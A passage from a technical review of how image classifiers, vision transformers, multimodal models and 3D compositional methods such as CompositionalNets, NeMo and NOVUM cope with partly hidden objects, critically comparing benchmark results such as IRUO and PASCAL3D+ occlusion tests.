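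*AmodalBox* (2026) found that automatic labelling methods still often fit 3D boxes to only the visible part of an object. Using learned shapes of whole objects gave large improvements for buses, trailers and construction vehicles. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) notes that standard datasets underrepresent partial occlusion, and got better boxes from YOLO26, a current detector, by fine-tuning it on roadside pictures.

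General-purpose AI models have the same weakness, at least with objects other than vehicles. In *BOP-Refer* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 14–21 points lower at drawing a 2D box around an object when a quarter to half of it was hidden than when less was hidden.

A detector in traffic can also use information that a single photograph lacks. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) combined detections from several viewpoints. For cars at least 20% hidden, fuller sharing between viewpoints raised average precision from 33.3% to 38.4% on one dataset and from 0.9% to 39.2% on another. Video helps too, because a vehicle hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) used a current detector, RT-DETR, on video from a bicycle-mounted camera and detected 308 of 315 overtaking vehicles. Four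 of the seven it missed were behind another vehicle in a nearer lane.

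## Do the gains hold for other objects and against newer networks?

Vehicles are close to an ideal case for a CompositionalNet because they are rigid, the tests used only a dozen classes, and most test pictures show the vehicle near the centre. In their longer 2020 article, Kortylewski and colleagues also tried the design on other kinds of object. It kept a small lead over an ordinary network under occlusion, but came last in an independent benchmark four years later.

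### Objects from ImageNet

The ImageNet test in which ResNeXt trained with CutOut had struggled also included CompositionalNets, as well as versions with 50 and 100 classes. Kortylewski and colleagues picked the classes at random, cropped each picture to the object and pasted on occluders from COCO, leaving out object types that were also ImageNet classes. The CompositionalNet in the table has a ResNeXt backbone with 1,024 vMF kernels and was trained only on unoccluded pictures.

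| Classes | Network | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ResNeXt, CutOut | 98.6% | 69.2% | 40.8% | 20.7% |
| 25 | CompositionalNet | 97.2% | 69.8% | 45.9% | 29.1% |
| 50 | ResNeXt, CutOut | 97.7% | 58.6% | 28.4% | 13.5% |
| 50 | CompositionalNet | 95.4% | 61.3% | 37.0% | 21.2% |
| 100 | ResNeXt, CutOut | 97.1% | 53.0% | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| 100 | CompositionalNet | 94.2% | 56.1% | 32.6% | 16.0% |

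With 100 classes at L3, the CompositionalNet classified about 800 of the 5,000 pictures correctly and ResNeXt about 525, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But it made twice as many errors as ResNeXt on whole objects, and its lead at L3 shrank from 8.4 percentage points with 25 classes to 5.5 with 100.

Kortylewski and colleagues call these results very promising, which seems generous. The CompositionalNet misclassified more than five in six pictures at L3 with 100 classes, whereas the same design recognised 83.3% of vehicles behind pasted objects. Some of the L3 pictures may be impossible to recognise, but the test has no human score for comparison, so it is unclear how many.

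The high scores on whole objects also need some caution. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the pretrained backbones had probably already learned from uncovered versions of the test pictures, which would have helped both networks.

Sharing kernels among classes worked reasonably well. The 100-class model had 512 kernels, or about five per class, and doubling that number raised its average by only 1.8 points. With 25 classes, 512 kernels did slightly better than 1,024.

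### A benchmark with real occlusion

In 2024 Kassaw and colleagues published IRUO (Image Recognition Under Occlusion), a dataset of about 88,000 pictures in 23 classes. They made the pictures by cropping single objects from frames of OVIS, a collection of videos whose makers had labelled each object as unoccluded, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. The training and test sets come from different videos, so no object appears in both.

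The benchmark is smaller than the number of pictures suggests, because the videos contain only about 3,500 objects, each shown in about 25 pictures on average. The test set has only about 1,000 different objects, so a difference of a point or two between networks is weak evidence that one is better.

Kassaw and colleagues compared 14 configurations of seven networks, with and without several kinds of augmentation. They fine-tuned them all on unoccluded pictures only, citing earlier work as evidence that training on occluded pictures doesn't help. This is a strange reading of the 2020 vehicle results, in which CutPaste prevented almost half of the errors. Because of this choice, IRUO compares networks without the easiest known remedy.

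The table gives results for seven of the configurations. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the researchers added artificial occluders to unoccluded pictures. ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, and Mixup is an augmentation method that blends two whole pictures and their labels.

| Network | Nothing hidden | Real, up to half | Real, over half | Pasted objects, over half | Zebra-print boxes, over half |
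|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% | 43.7% | 24.9% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 40.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% | 73.1% | 75.4% |

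The CompositionalNet was the least accurate network at every level of real occlusion, about ten points behind even VGG-16. Swin with Mixup was the most accurate. Mixup and CutMix made little difference with real occluders. CutMix raised ResNeXt's score on objects behind zebra-print boxes from 26.7% to 48.4%, but slightly lowered its score on objects more than half hidden by real occluders.

Because zebras are one of the 23 classes, the zebra-print boxes unintentionally test whether false evidence misleads a network. A network that recognises zebras mainly by their stripes could easily label a dog partly covered by one of these boxes "zebra". Kassaw and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but such errors would explain why ResNeXt and DeiT did so much worse with these boxes than with pasted objects, though Swin was hardly affected.

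### Does accuracy on whole objects predict accuracy on hidden ones?

Kassaw and colleagues found that the networks ranked in much the same order at every level of real occlusion. Each network's accuracy was 29 to 35 points lower on objects more than half hidden than on fully visible ones. They conclude that none of the networks has a special advantage under occlusion, and that improving accuracy on fully visible objects also improves it on partly hidden ones.

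The same loss in points can still be a larger share of one network's original accuracy than of another's. When more than half of the object was hidden, Swin with Mixup kept 67% of its original accuracy, VGG-16 kept 57% and the CompositionalNet kept 48%. By this measure, the better networks were also more robust.

The rule is also less useful when every network is almost perfect on whole objects. In the vehicle tests, three versions of VGG-16 differed by less than a point on whole vehicles but by almost 20 points at L3. IRUO's unoccluded scores range from 67% to 89%, so they are a much better measure of each network's quality.

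Even within IRUO, the rule works less well for artificial occluders. ResNet-50 was 3.8 points ahead of VGG-16 on whole objects but 6.7 points behind it when pasted objects hid more than half of the object. ViT-B ranked eighth of 14 when real occluders hid up to half of the object, but last with every type of artificial occluder. Kassaw and colleagues still consider artificial occlusion a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when ranking networks, because a statistical test showed that the rankings agreed far more than expected by chance. But that level of agreement is easy to reach in this group, because three versions of Swin and three of DeiT took the top six places with every type of occluder except the zebra-print boxes. Artificial occluders can evidently separate very good networks from poor ones, but they are less reliable for ranking networks of similar quality.

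### Was the benchmark fair to the CompositionalNet?

The most obvious objection is that IRUO contains few vehicles, because Kassaw and colleagues removed the boat and vehicle classes, which had too few unoccluded examples. Aeroplanes remain, but many of the other classes are animals, such as tigers, parrots and fish, which change shape too much for a few fixed templates to match.

The CompositionalNet was already 8.8 points behind VGG-16 on unoccluded objects, and the gap grew only to 10.9 points when more than half of the object was hidden. Most of the gap was therefore not caused by occlusion, and more likely came from difficulty with flexible shapes. Crops centred on only the visible part of an object may also have hurt the CompositionalNet, but they can't explain its errors on unoccluded objects.

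Kassaw and colleagues also don't say which backbone their CompositionalNet used. If it was VGG-16, the comparison with Swin tests the older backbone as much as the compositional head. A better backbone would probably have helped, but perhaps not enough. In the COCO vehicle test, replacing VGG-16 with ResNeXt raised the CompositionalNet's average by six points. The same gain on IRUO would still leave it less accurate than an ordinary VGG-16 at every level of occlusion.

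The CompositionalNet compared more favourably when pasted objects hid more than half of the object. It lost 23 points compared with its score on whole objects, while VGG-16 lost 27.5 and ResNet-50 lost 38. Although it started from a much lower score, it overtook ResNet-50. The compositional approach had been most successful with this kind of occluder in 2019, so some of its robustness seems to have carried over to the new classes.

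The researchers tuned the settings of every network, including the weights of the CompositionalNet's two extra losses, rather than reusing settings meant for vehicles. But they don't report testing their version on the original vehicle pictures, which would have shown whether it worked as intended, so a fault in the set-up remains possible. IRUO is good evidence that the 2020 design doesn't transfer easily to animals in video frames, but we can learn little from it about partly hidden cars.

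### The groceries test

The other independent test, *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (October 2025), used ten grocery products. The training set had 250 pictures of the products by themselves. The test pictures came from a set of 500 photographs taken around one home, with products behind other objects, in shadow or in poor light. The context-aware CompositionalNet did very badly, as the earlier comparison with YOLOv3 showed. Its precision was 2% for cartons of orange juice and no higher than 38% for any product.

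The researchers included the CompositionalNet partly because they could find few other methods to compare with. Their aim was to test a way of using the scene, such as a cupboard, counter or refrigerator, to correct a detector's first guess. For each box, the method chooses the product *o* with the highest value of

P(*o* | box) × P(*o* | scene)

The second factor is the share of labelled products in that type of scene that are *o*. In the refrigerator, 21% of the labelled products were orange juice and none were canned chowder. If a detector gives a box in the refrigerator a score of 0.5 for chowder and 0.4 for orange juice, the method changes the answer to orange juice. But the method can never recognise a can of chowder in the refrigerator, however clearly visible, because the second factor is zero.

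The method raised YOLOv3's precision from 51.1% to 57.4% when the detector had trained only on unoccluded products. Adding occluded pictures to the training set raised the precision of YOLOv3 alone much further, to 79.2%. Using the scene as well added only 1.9 points. The two experiments may not have used identical test pictures, but the 28-point gain, like the vehicle results, suggests that training on occluded pictures should come before more complicated remedies.

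### How close do the best networks come to people?

Kassaw and colleagues asked 20 people to each classify 200 pictures from a subset of 552, with eight pictures per class at each level of occlusion. They left out small and blurred pictures to isolate the effect of occlusion. Participants classified each picture by answering a series of questions that started with broad categories, so they didn't have to remember all 23 classes. The researchers excluded two people who consistently did worse than others on the same pictures.

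| | Nothing hidden | Up to half | Over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin was within three percentage points of people at every level. Each level has only 184 pictures, so its deficit under occlusion is about five pictures per level, too few to establish that people are better. VGG-16 was almost 25 points behind people on the most heavily hidden objects. The large gap between people and networks in the 2019 vehicle studies was therefore probably due partly to the networks' age.

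The human scores may underestimate how much information the pictures contain. They average the scores of individuals, and about seven people saw each picture, so taking the majority answer might have given a higher score. Some pictures also contain several objects. The researchers marked the centre of each picture to show which object they meant, but if a person stands behind a post, the mark may fall on the post. That could partly explain why people named only 80% of these objects, compared with 98.3% of the vehicles in the 2019 test at L3.

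Kassaw and colleagues also checked whether fine distinctions, such as between parrots and other birds, had put people at a disadvantage. Scoring the answers by broader categories barely changed the gap.

### Why vision transformers tolerate missing patches

A vision transformer represents each patch of the picture, often 16 by 16 pixels, as a vector. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches:

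new vector for patch *i* = Σ_j *a*_ij *v*_j, where *a*_ij = exp(*s*_ij) / Σ_k exp(*s*_ik)

Here *v*_j is the information from patch *j*, and *s*_ij is a learned measure of how relevant patch *j* is to patch *i*. Suppose a picture has four patches, two showing a car and two blank. If the relevance scores are 2 for the car patches and 0 for the blank ones, the two blank patches together get only 12% of the weight. A convolution applies the same weights to every picture, so it cannot reduce a blank region's influence as directly. Swin applies self-attention within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer.

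Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested this tolerance in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* by blanking random patches in ImageNet pictures. With half the patches missing, a small DeiT still classified 70% of the pictures correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A larger DeiT scored 37% with nine tenths of the picture missing. Its later layers gave most weight to the patches still visible.

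They then measured how much the final features changed. With half the patches blank, the correlation between the features of the original and altered pictures was 0.77 for the larger DeiT and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

The test suits transformers unusually well because it blanks whole patches on their own grid and leaves every other patch untouched. For a CNN, the same pattern creates artificial edges across the image. A single solid occluder harms a CNN much less. In IRUO, ResNet-50 still recognised 50.3% of objects when white boxes covered more than half of each one.

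DeiT's usual training also includes heavy augmentation, so its advantage may not come from self-attention alone. In IRUO, DeiT-B and ViT-B have the same architecture but different training. White boxes covering up to half of the object lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 86.2% to 85.4%, but ViT-B's fell from 80.0% to 41.1%. This could mean that training matters more than architecture, or something may have gone wrong with this particular ViT-B. Naseer and colleagues found that ordinary ViTs tolerated blank patches well. The ViT in IRUO also scored 12.6 points lower on the unoccluded pictures in the human test than on the full set, while no other network's score differed by as much as five points.

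To isolate the effect of architecture, the two kinds of network should have had the same training. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues made such a comparison in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025). CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and can then classify a new picture by comparing it with written class names. The researchers tested them on 18 types of military vehicle, covering between 0% and 100% of each picture in steps of 5%. They measured robustness as

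average accuracy over all levels / accuracy with nothing covered

An original CLIP model with a CNN and one with a vision transformer both recognised 34.8% of the uncovered vehicles. Averaged over five kinds of occluder, the transformer's robustness score was 61.7% and the CNN's was 48.4%. The difference was largest for simulated rain (54.7% against 32.6%). When a solid grey area moved across the picture from one side, the scores were almost the same (74.8% and 72.2%). The transformer's advantage seems to depend on the occluder, and may be small when one large object covers one side of a vehicle.

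### Fences, rain and snow

A fence and a wall may hide the same share of a car, but the fence leaves small pieces visible all over it. Kassaw and colleagues call occluders like the fence diffuse. They measure diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluding pixels. It is almost zero for a solid box and high for fine mesh.

Researchers covered objects with solid grey boxes, straight lines and grids, or slanted lines, then compared Swin with five new participants. Swin performed nearly as well as people when solid boxes hid much of the object, but fell further behind with lines and grids. At the highest level, with 70–90% of the object hidden, the difference between solid and diffuse occluders was about nine points.

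A second experiment used patterns of squares with sides of 1 to 16 pixels. Squares of 4 pixels or less hurt Swin more, relative to people, than squares of 8 or 16 pixels covering the same share of the picture.

Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small occluders contaminate the patches. Suppose a chessboard pattern hides half the picture. If the squares are one pixel wide, every 4-by-4 patch loses half its pixels. If they are 16 pixels wide, half the patches can be fully visible, and self-attention can give the others less weight.

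The human scores in these experiments are uncertain because each experiment spread about 250 pictures over several occluders and occlusion levels, leaving only about 20 answers for each combination. The results for vehicles are stronger evidence. One of the better CLIP-type models that van Woerden and colleagues tested recognised 81.0% of uncovered vehicles. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when the occluders were six solid bars, but by 60.2 points when they were thin streaks of simulated rain.

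But contaminated patches can't be the whole explanation, because snow and rain hurt the CNN-based CLIP model even more, and a CNN doesn't divide the picture into patches. Fine occluders also add false edges across the picture and break up the textures and outlines that both kinds of network use.

Larger models were more robust. Within one model family, the average robustness score rose from 56.0% for a model with 90 million parameters to 76.6% for one with 1.88 billion. The larger models were also given more detailed images, so size may not explain the whole increase.

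Van Woerden and colleagues warn that adapting a model to a particular task can make it less robust. Training a new final layer on military vehicles raised one model's accuracy on uncovered pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but lowered its robustness score for snow from 54.0% to 36.0%. Multiplying the accuracy by the robustness score gives the average accuracy under snow, which was 30.0% before training and 31.7% afterwards. The adapted model was therefore no worse in snow, and its score fell because its accuracy on uncovered pictures rose much more.

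### Does a modern network still need to find the occluder?

In *OASIC*, Gijzen and colleagues found that locating and discounting the occluder, as CompositionalNets do, also helps DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The network had to tell apart 196 kinds of car with up to 90% of the picture covered. Leaves and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or plain grey patches, and often drew the network's attention from the car to the occluder.

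Their method stores features from one unoccluded picture of each kind of car. It compares each region of a new picture with these features, marks regions without a good match as occluded and paints them grey. It also estimates how much of the picture is covered and chooses between versions of the network trained with different amounts of grey covering.

Together, the two steps raised a summary score for accuracy across all levels of occlusion by 18.5 points over standard training on occluded pictures, and by 23.7 points over training only on unoccluded pictures. Locating the occluder evidently still helps when the pretrained network is strong. Unlike a CompositionalNet, the method doesn't need a template of where each part belongs, so it may adapt more easily to other objects. But Gijzen and colleagues tested it only on cars with artificial occluders.

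The type of pretraining matters too. *PoseBench* (2026) tested how well the features of pretrained models represent an object's orientation. DINOv2 lost the least accuracy as less of the object's surface was visible, while a vision transformer pretrained with class labels was among those that lost the most. DeiT III hardly changed, but only because it did poorly at every level of visibility. Recognising orientation is a different task from naming an object, so these results don't show which model would be best at classifying partly hidden vehicles.

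### Multimodal models

Multimodal language models can answer written questions about a picture. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 of them on 4,588 questions about 1,365 photographs with artificially added objects. The questions were about whether an object was partly hidden, what the whole object looked like, or what share of it was covered. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.2%, compared with 89.6% for people and 35% for guessing. The human score comes from only three volunteers, but each answered 500 questions.

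Many models couldn't reliably tell that an object was occluded. On these yes-or-no questions, Claude 4 Opus scored 51.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.7%, while people scored 96.7%. The models were more likely to miss an occlusion than to report one that wasn't there. Letting a model reason before answering raised its overall score by about five points.

Performance also fell as more of the object was hidden. When the models had to choose the correct description of a whole object from four options, their average accuracy was 57.3% with less than a fifth hidden and 36.8% with at least two fifths hidden. In one question about the number of tyres on a partly covered truck, only two of the 22 models gave the correct answer of 12.

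These questions usually name the object, so a wrong answer doesn't mean the model failed to recognise it. A model could identify a truck easily and still miscount its tyres.

Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, tested whether models could count objects hidden behind a black box. The objects form a regular pattern, such as rows of bottle caps, so it is possible to work out how many the box covers. For a correct count *y* and an answer *ŷ*, the error is

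|*y* − *ŷ*| / (*y* + *ŷ*)

Answering 8 when there are 12 objects, for example, gives an error of 20%. On real photographs, GPT-4o's average error was 13.3% without the box and 14.8% with it. Three smaller models had errors of 29–33% with the box. On a sample of 100 of these covered photographs, people had an error of 3.8% and GPT-4o 14.1%.

GPT-4o's error rose only slightly when the box was added, which suggests that most of its difficulty was with counting. To separate counting from inferring hidden objects, Pothiraj and colleagues gave it the objects' coordinates as text. Its error fell to 2.9% when it had the coordinates of every object, including the hidden ones, but was 9.2% when it had only those of the visible objects. Inferring the hidden objects was therefore also a substantial problem, which the counting errors had partly concealed.

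CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, had an error of 10.3% on a subset of the covered photographs. It still beat all the language models there, although they could in principle have worked out the hidden part of the pattern. *Beyond Visible Evidence* (2025) points out that real scenes are often less regular than these patterns. Its method, CountOCC, reconstructs the features of hidden objects instead of extending a visible pattern.

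Pothiraj and colleagues write that multimodal models already classify single occluded objects accurately, but they cite IRUO, which didn't test any multimodal models. The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer ones may do considerably better. The more recent *BOP-Refer* results suggest that current models still have difficulty with occlusion, at least when they have to locate an object precisely.

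## How has the compositional approach developed since 2020?

A CompositionalNet has only four flat templates for each class, so a view that was rare in training may fit none of them well.

Adding templates would require many more weights and leave few training pictures for each template. Covering 12 directions around the object, four camera heights and three tilts would take 144 templates per class, or over 14 million weights at about 100,000 per template. PASCAL3D+ has about 920 training pictures per class in the split used for most of the work below, or about six per template. The model would also have to learn where the wheels belong separately for each template, although they are the same wheels seen from different angles.

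Several of the 2020 researchers therefore moved the parts from flat grids onto a 3D shape, which a program can turn to any viewpoint.

### Parts on a 3D mesh

*NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) attached a feature vector to each vertex (corner point) of a 3D mesh. The aim was to estimate an object's pose (its orientation relative to the camera) when its class was already known.

For any pose, the program works out where each vertex would appear in the picture and produces a predicted feature map. This is called rendering, as in computer graphics, but it produces features instead of colours. The program then compares the predicted map with the one from the backbone. Features vary less than colours between one car and another, so the mismatch changes smoothly as the mesh turns. The program tries 144 poses, picks the best and adjusts its angles in small steps to reduce the mismatch.

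NeMo handles occlusion much as a CompositionalNet does. At each position that the mesh covers, it compares the observed feature *f* with the vertex's feature θ and with a general background feature β. Leaving out constants and prior probabilities, the mismatch is

min{ ‖*f* − θ‖², ‖*f* − β‖² }

If a pedestrian covers a car door, the features there should be closer to β than to the door's features. The program then treats the position as occluded.

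The backbone also needs special training. A front tyre and a rear tyre look almost the same, so a car facing left could match a mesh facing right. Wang and colleagues used contrastive learning, which pushes the features of different points on the object away from one another and from the background.

The table shows how often each method came within 30 degrees of the true orientation, across all twelve PASCAL3D+ categories. The occluders are pasted objects. StarMap is an earlier method that locates landmarks on the object.

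| Method | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one per category | 87.6% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 43.1% |
| StarMap | 89.4% | 71.1% | 47.2% | 22.9% |
| NeMo, detailed mesh | 84.1% | 73.1% | 59.9% | 41.3% |
| NeMo, one box per subtype | 86.7% | 77.2% | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| NeMo, one box per category | 86.1% | 76.0% | 63.9% | 46.8% |

A plain box worked better than a detailed mesh, perhaps because simplifying the original meshes had removed important parts. The best version beat ResNet-50 by only four points at L3, but its estimates were more precise: 17.8% were within 10 degrees, compared with 9.9% for ResNet-50.

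NeMo's lead at L3 came largely from cars. It got within 30 degrees for 65.5% of cars, compared with 42.0% for ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 did better on buses (57.8% to 56.0%) and trains (82.8% to 43.2%). The published averages seem to weight categories by their number of pictures. With equal weights, ResNet-50 would be slightly ahead at L3, by 45.6% to 44.1%, although NeMo would still lead within 10 degrees. Wang and colleagues' description of NeMo as exceptionally robust to partial occlusion is fair for cars but not for every vehicle.

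Modelling the occluder contributed little to NeMo's accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at L0 and 2.7 at L3, whereas replacing the contrastive features with ordinary ImageNet features lowered it by 17 and 20 points. Most of NeMo's robustness therefore came from having a distinctive feature for each point on the object.

The best evidence for using a 3D shape comes from tests on viewpoints missing from the training set. Wang and colleagues trained the methods on front and rear views and tested them on side views. For cars, ResNet-50's accuracy was 97.2% on the familiar views and 52.5% on the new ones, while NeMo scored about 97% on both. NeMo can presumably learn a door's features from an oblique view and use its mesh to place them where the door would appear from the side.

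NeMo needs a pose label for every training picture and a separate backbone for each category. To estimate a pose, it also needs the object's position and size as input, and it takes about eight seconds per picture.

### Using the 3D model to classify

NeMo can be used as a classifier by fitting the mesh of every category and choosing the best match. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *NOVUM* and got 88.0% accuracy on unoccluded pictures but only 22.3% at L3. NeMo learns each category's features separately, so its training doesn't prevent a bus feature from resembling a car feature.

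NOVUM uses one backbone for all categories and trains it to keep the categories' features distinct. It replaces the mesh with about 1,100 small, soft-edged blobs, called 3D Gaussians, arranged on a box. Each blob has its own feature vector *C*_k. The model also stores 2,560 background features β_n, sampled from parts of the training pictures that the object doesn't cover.

To classify a picture, NOVUM ignores where the blobs are. The score for class *y* is

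*s*_y = Σₚ max{ max_k *f*ₚ · *C*_k, max_n *f*ₚ · β_n }

where *k* runs over the blobs of class *y*. A wheel-like feature therefore counts as evidence for "car" wherever it appears. Apart from constants, each similarity is the logarithm of a vMF likelihood, so adding them is consistent with the probability model, which was unclear for the 2020 score.

This makes the classifier resemble a bag of features, although the 3D arrangement still matters during training. The program uses pose labels to match each blob to its position in the picture, so it can learn a different feature for each region of the object. With a single feature per class and no background features, accuracy at L3 was 44.0%, compared with 53.0% for a box without background features. The shape hardly mattered, since accuracy was 59.0% with a sphere and 59.2% with a box when both had background features.

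| Network | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% |
| Swin-T | 99.4% | 93.6% | 77.5% | 46.2% |
| ViT-B | 99.3% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 49.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4% | 95.3% | 81.3% | 50.9% |
| NOVUM, no background features | 99.3% | 97.0% | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| NOVUM | 99.5% | 97.2% | 88.3% | 59.2% |

The background features added 6.2 points at L3 but almost nothing at L0, so explicitly modelling regions that don't fit the object helped here. Some of the gain may come from training, because the background features also help to spread the object features apart.

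NOVUM's 59.2% at L3 is not directly comparable with the 88.4% that the best VGG-16 CompositionalNet scored with pasted objects, because the tests differ. The test used for NOVUM includes furniture and household objects, and its occluders cover the background as well as the object. Jesslen and colleagues did not test a CompositionalNet on it.

The ordinary networks compared with NOVUM were trained without pasted occluders, using only standard changes such as rotating and flipping the pictures. In earlier tests on real photographs of vehicles, training ordinary networks with pasted occluders had removed most of the CompositionalNets' lead. It could also shrink NOVUM's lead of 8.3 points over ConvNeXt at occlusion level L3.

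NOVUM takes 0.01–0.02 seconds to classify an image, about as long as an ordinary network, and 0.21 seconds to estimate the pose. Its pose accuracy under occlusion is harder to interpret because Jesslen and colleagues report that an average of 63.1% of estimates fall within 30 degrees of the true pose, but their scores for the three occlusion levels average 68.9%. NOVUM's lead over NeMo is therefore either about one percentage point or nearly seven.

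NOVUM still needs pose labels for training, and its fixed shape poorly fits categories whose members vary greatly. Jesslen and colleagues suggest deformable shapes as a next step.

### Adapting to new conditions without labels

Bad weather or an unfamiliar paint pattern can change what a part looks like without moving it. In *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification*, Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille (2024) found that CompositionalNets perform poorly under such changes. To address this, they adapt a model to new conditions using unlabelled images, and keep the explicit occluder model.

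They noticed that some vMF kernels hardly differ between familiar and new pictures, while others have no equivalent. Wheels and licence plates, for example, may look much the same when the rest of the vehicle doesn't. Their method therefore starts from the old kernels and moves each one towards the features it matches in the new pictures:

new μ_k = ψ_k *m*_k + (1 − ψ_k) μ_k

Here *m*_k is the average of those matching features, and ψ_k controls how far the kernel moves, from 0, where it stays in place, to 1, where it depends only on the new pictures. This requires no labels, because kernels describe local patterns rather than classes.

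The program then uses the adapted kernels to relearn the spatial templates from the original labelled pictures. This step assumes that a bus in snow has its wheels in the same places as a bus in sunshine. Finally, the model predicts labels for the new pictures and uses these labelled pictures to refine its templates.

The researchers tested the method on OOD-CV, a set of photographs with unusual weather, textures, poses, shapes or surroundings, and on copies of those photographs with occluders pasted on. They also tested it on PASCAL3D+ images with artificial snow, and on real PASCAL3D+ images after training on computer-generated ones.

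| Test | CompositionalNet, L0 | Adapted model, L0 | CompositionalNet, L3 | Adapted model, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-CV, all changes | 72.0% | 85.0% | 41.5% | 50.1% |
| Artificial snow | 52.9% | 89.0% | 21.0% | 52.3% |
| Computer-generated to real | 94.0% | 99.2% | 34.7% | 75.3% |

These gains are large, but the adapted model was trained with unlabelled pictures of the new conditions and the CompositionalNet was not. Other methods that use such pictures are a fairer comparison. The closest of these on OOD-CV, CST, scored 84.0% at L0 and 47.7% at L3, so the compositional method led by only one point at L0 and 2.4 points at L3. But CST had the advantage of ImageNet pretraining, which Kaushik and colleagues avoided for their own model.

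Adapting the kernels and relearning the templates produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy at L3 from 40.0% to 49.8% in one set of results. Refining with guessed labels then raised it to 56.7%. The published table labels these results as covering all the changes in OOD-CV, but the figures match the separate scores for unusual shapes.

Unlike NeMo and NOVUM, the method needs no pose labels. But it needs a collection of pictures from the new conditions before it can adapt, so it would be more useful for preparing a system for winter than for coping with sudden fog.

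### Outlining the hidden part

Amodal segmentation means marking an object's full outline, including the part behind the occluder. Sun and colleagues extended the CompositionalNet to separate the object from its background. They added a model of the surroundings and a shape prior, which gives the probability that each position in a template belongs to the object.

The program makes two decisions at each position. It first asks whether the position belongs to the object's full shape, and answers yes if

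*P*(shape) × p(*f* | object) > (1 − *P*(shape)) × p(*f* | surroundings)

It then checks whether the occluder model explains the feature better than the chosen explanation does. A position that belongs to the object's shape but looks like an occluder counts as a hidden part of the object.

Suppose a tree trunk covers the middle of a car door. In this example, with invented values, the shape prior there is 0.9, and the trunk's features have a likelihood of 0.02 under the car model, 0.04 under the surroundings model and 0.2 under the occluder model. The program first compares the car (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018) with the surroundings (0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004) and assigns the position to the car, even though the trunk looks more like the surroundings. It then compares the car model with the occluder model, which fits ten times as well, so it marks the position as a hidden part of the car.

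A high enough likelihood under the surroundings model can still outweigh the shape prior. If that likelihood were 0.3, perhaps because cars in the training pictures often stood in front of trees, the program would treat the trunk as background and leave a hole in the car's outline.

Sun and colleagues trained the model only on unoccluded objects, with class labels and bounding boxes but no outlines. They report that it clearly outperformed other methods trained with the same labels, and that when much of the object was hidden, it even outperformed methods trained on full outlines. One of their test sets, KINS, contains real traffic scenes, but people had to estimate the hidden outlines, so part of the measured error may come from mistakes in the labels.

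### Recent methods without an occluder model

NeMo, NOVUM and the models of Kaushik and Sun compare the object with an alternative explanation at each position, but three newer methods do not.

*Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (Foo, Hsu and Lee, 2025) represents an object as a graph whose nodes are parts and whose connections record the parts' relative positions. The paper's program, ECO-Net, needs no labels. It splits each picture into regions of similar pixels and describes each region's shape by arrows from its centre to points on its edge. It then looks for neighbouring regions that repeatedly appear together in the same arrangement, and stores each such group as an object.

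Joining only neighbouring pairs of parts, step by step, keeps the search manageable because it avoids checking every combination of connections. Twenty parts have 190 possible connections, which can be combined in about 10⁵⁷ ways.

To test occlusion, Foo and colleagues trained ECO-Net on scenes of fully visible objects, then tested whether it could recover whole objects by recalling their missing parts when as little as 25% of an object was visible. They report that it beat every method they compared it with by a large margin. The scenes were simple drawings and computer-generated arrangements of household objects, so the result is weak evidence of how ECO-Net would perform on vehicles in traffic. An occluder also changes the outline of any part it cuts across, which could make that part hard to match, so ECO-Net probably works best when some parts remain completely visible.

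*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (June 2026) keeps NeMo's idea of matching a picture to a simple 3D shape but does not need pose labels. It uses the same cube for every category and learns from about 160,000 object videos. It relates the views within each video using software that reconstructs the camera's movement. The network learns to match each pixel of the object to a point on the cube, while the training program finds how to rotate each video's coordinates to fit the cube.

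During training, the program sometimes covers one or two patches of the picture, each 5–30% of its area. To estimate a pose, it uses RANSAC, which calculates poses from small random samples of the matches and keeps the pose that fits the most other matches. Matches on an occluder tend not to fit, so RANSAC discards them without needing a model of what an occluder looks like. The researchers credit both techniques for the program's robustness, but did not test removing either one.

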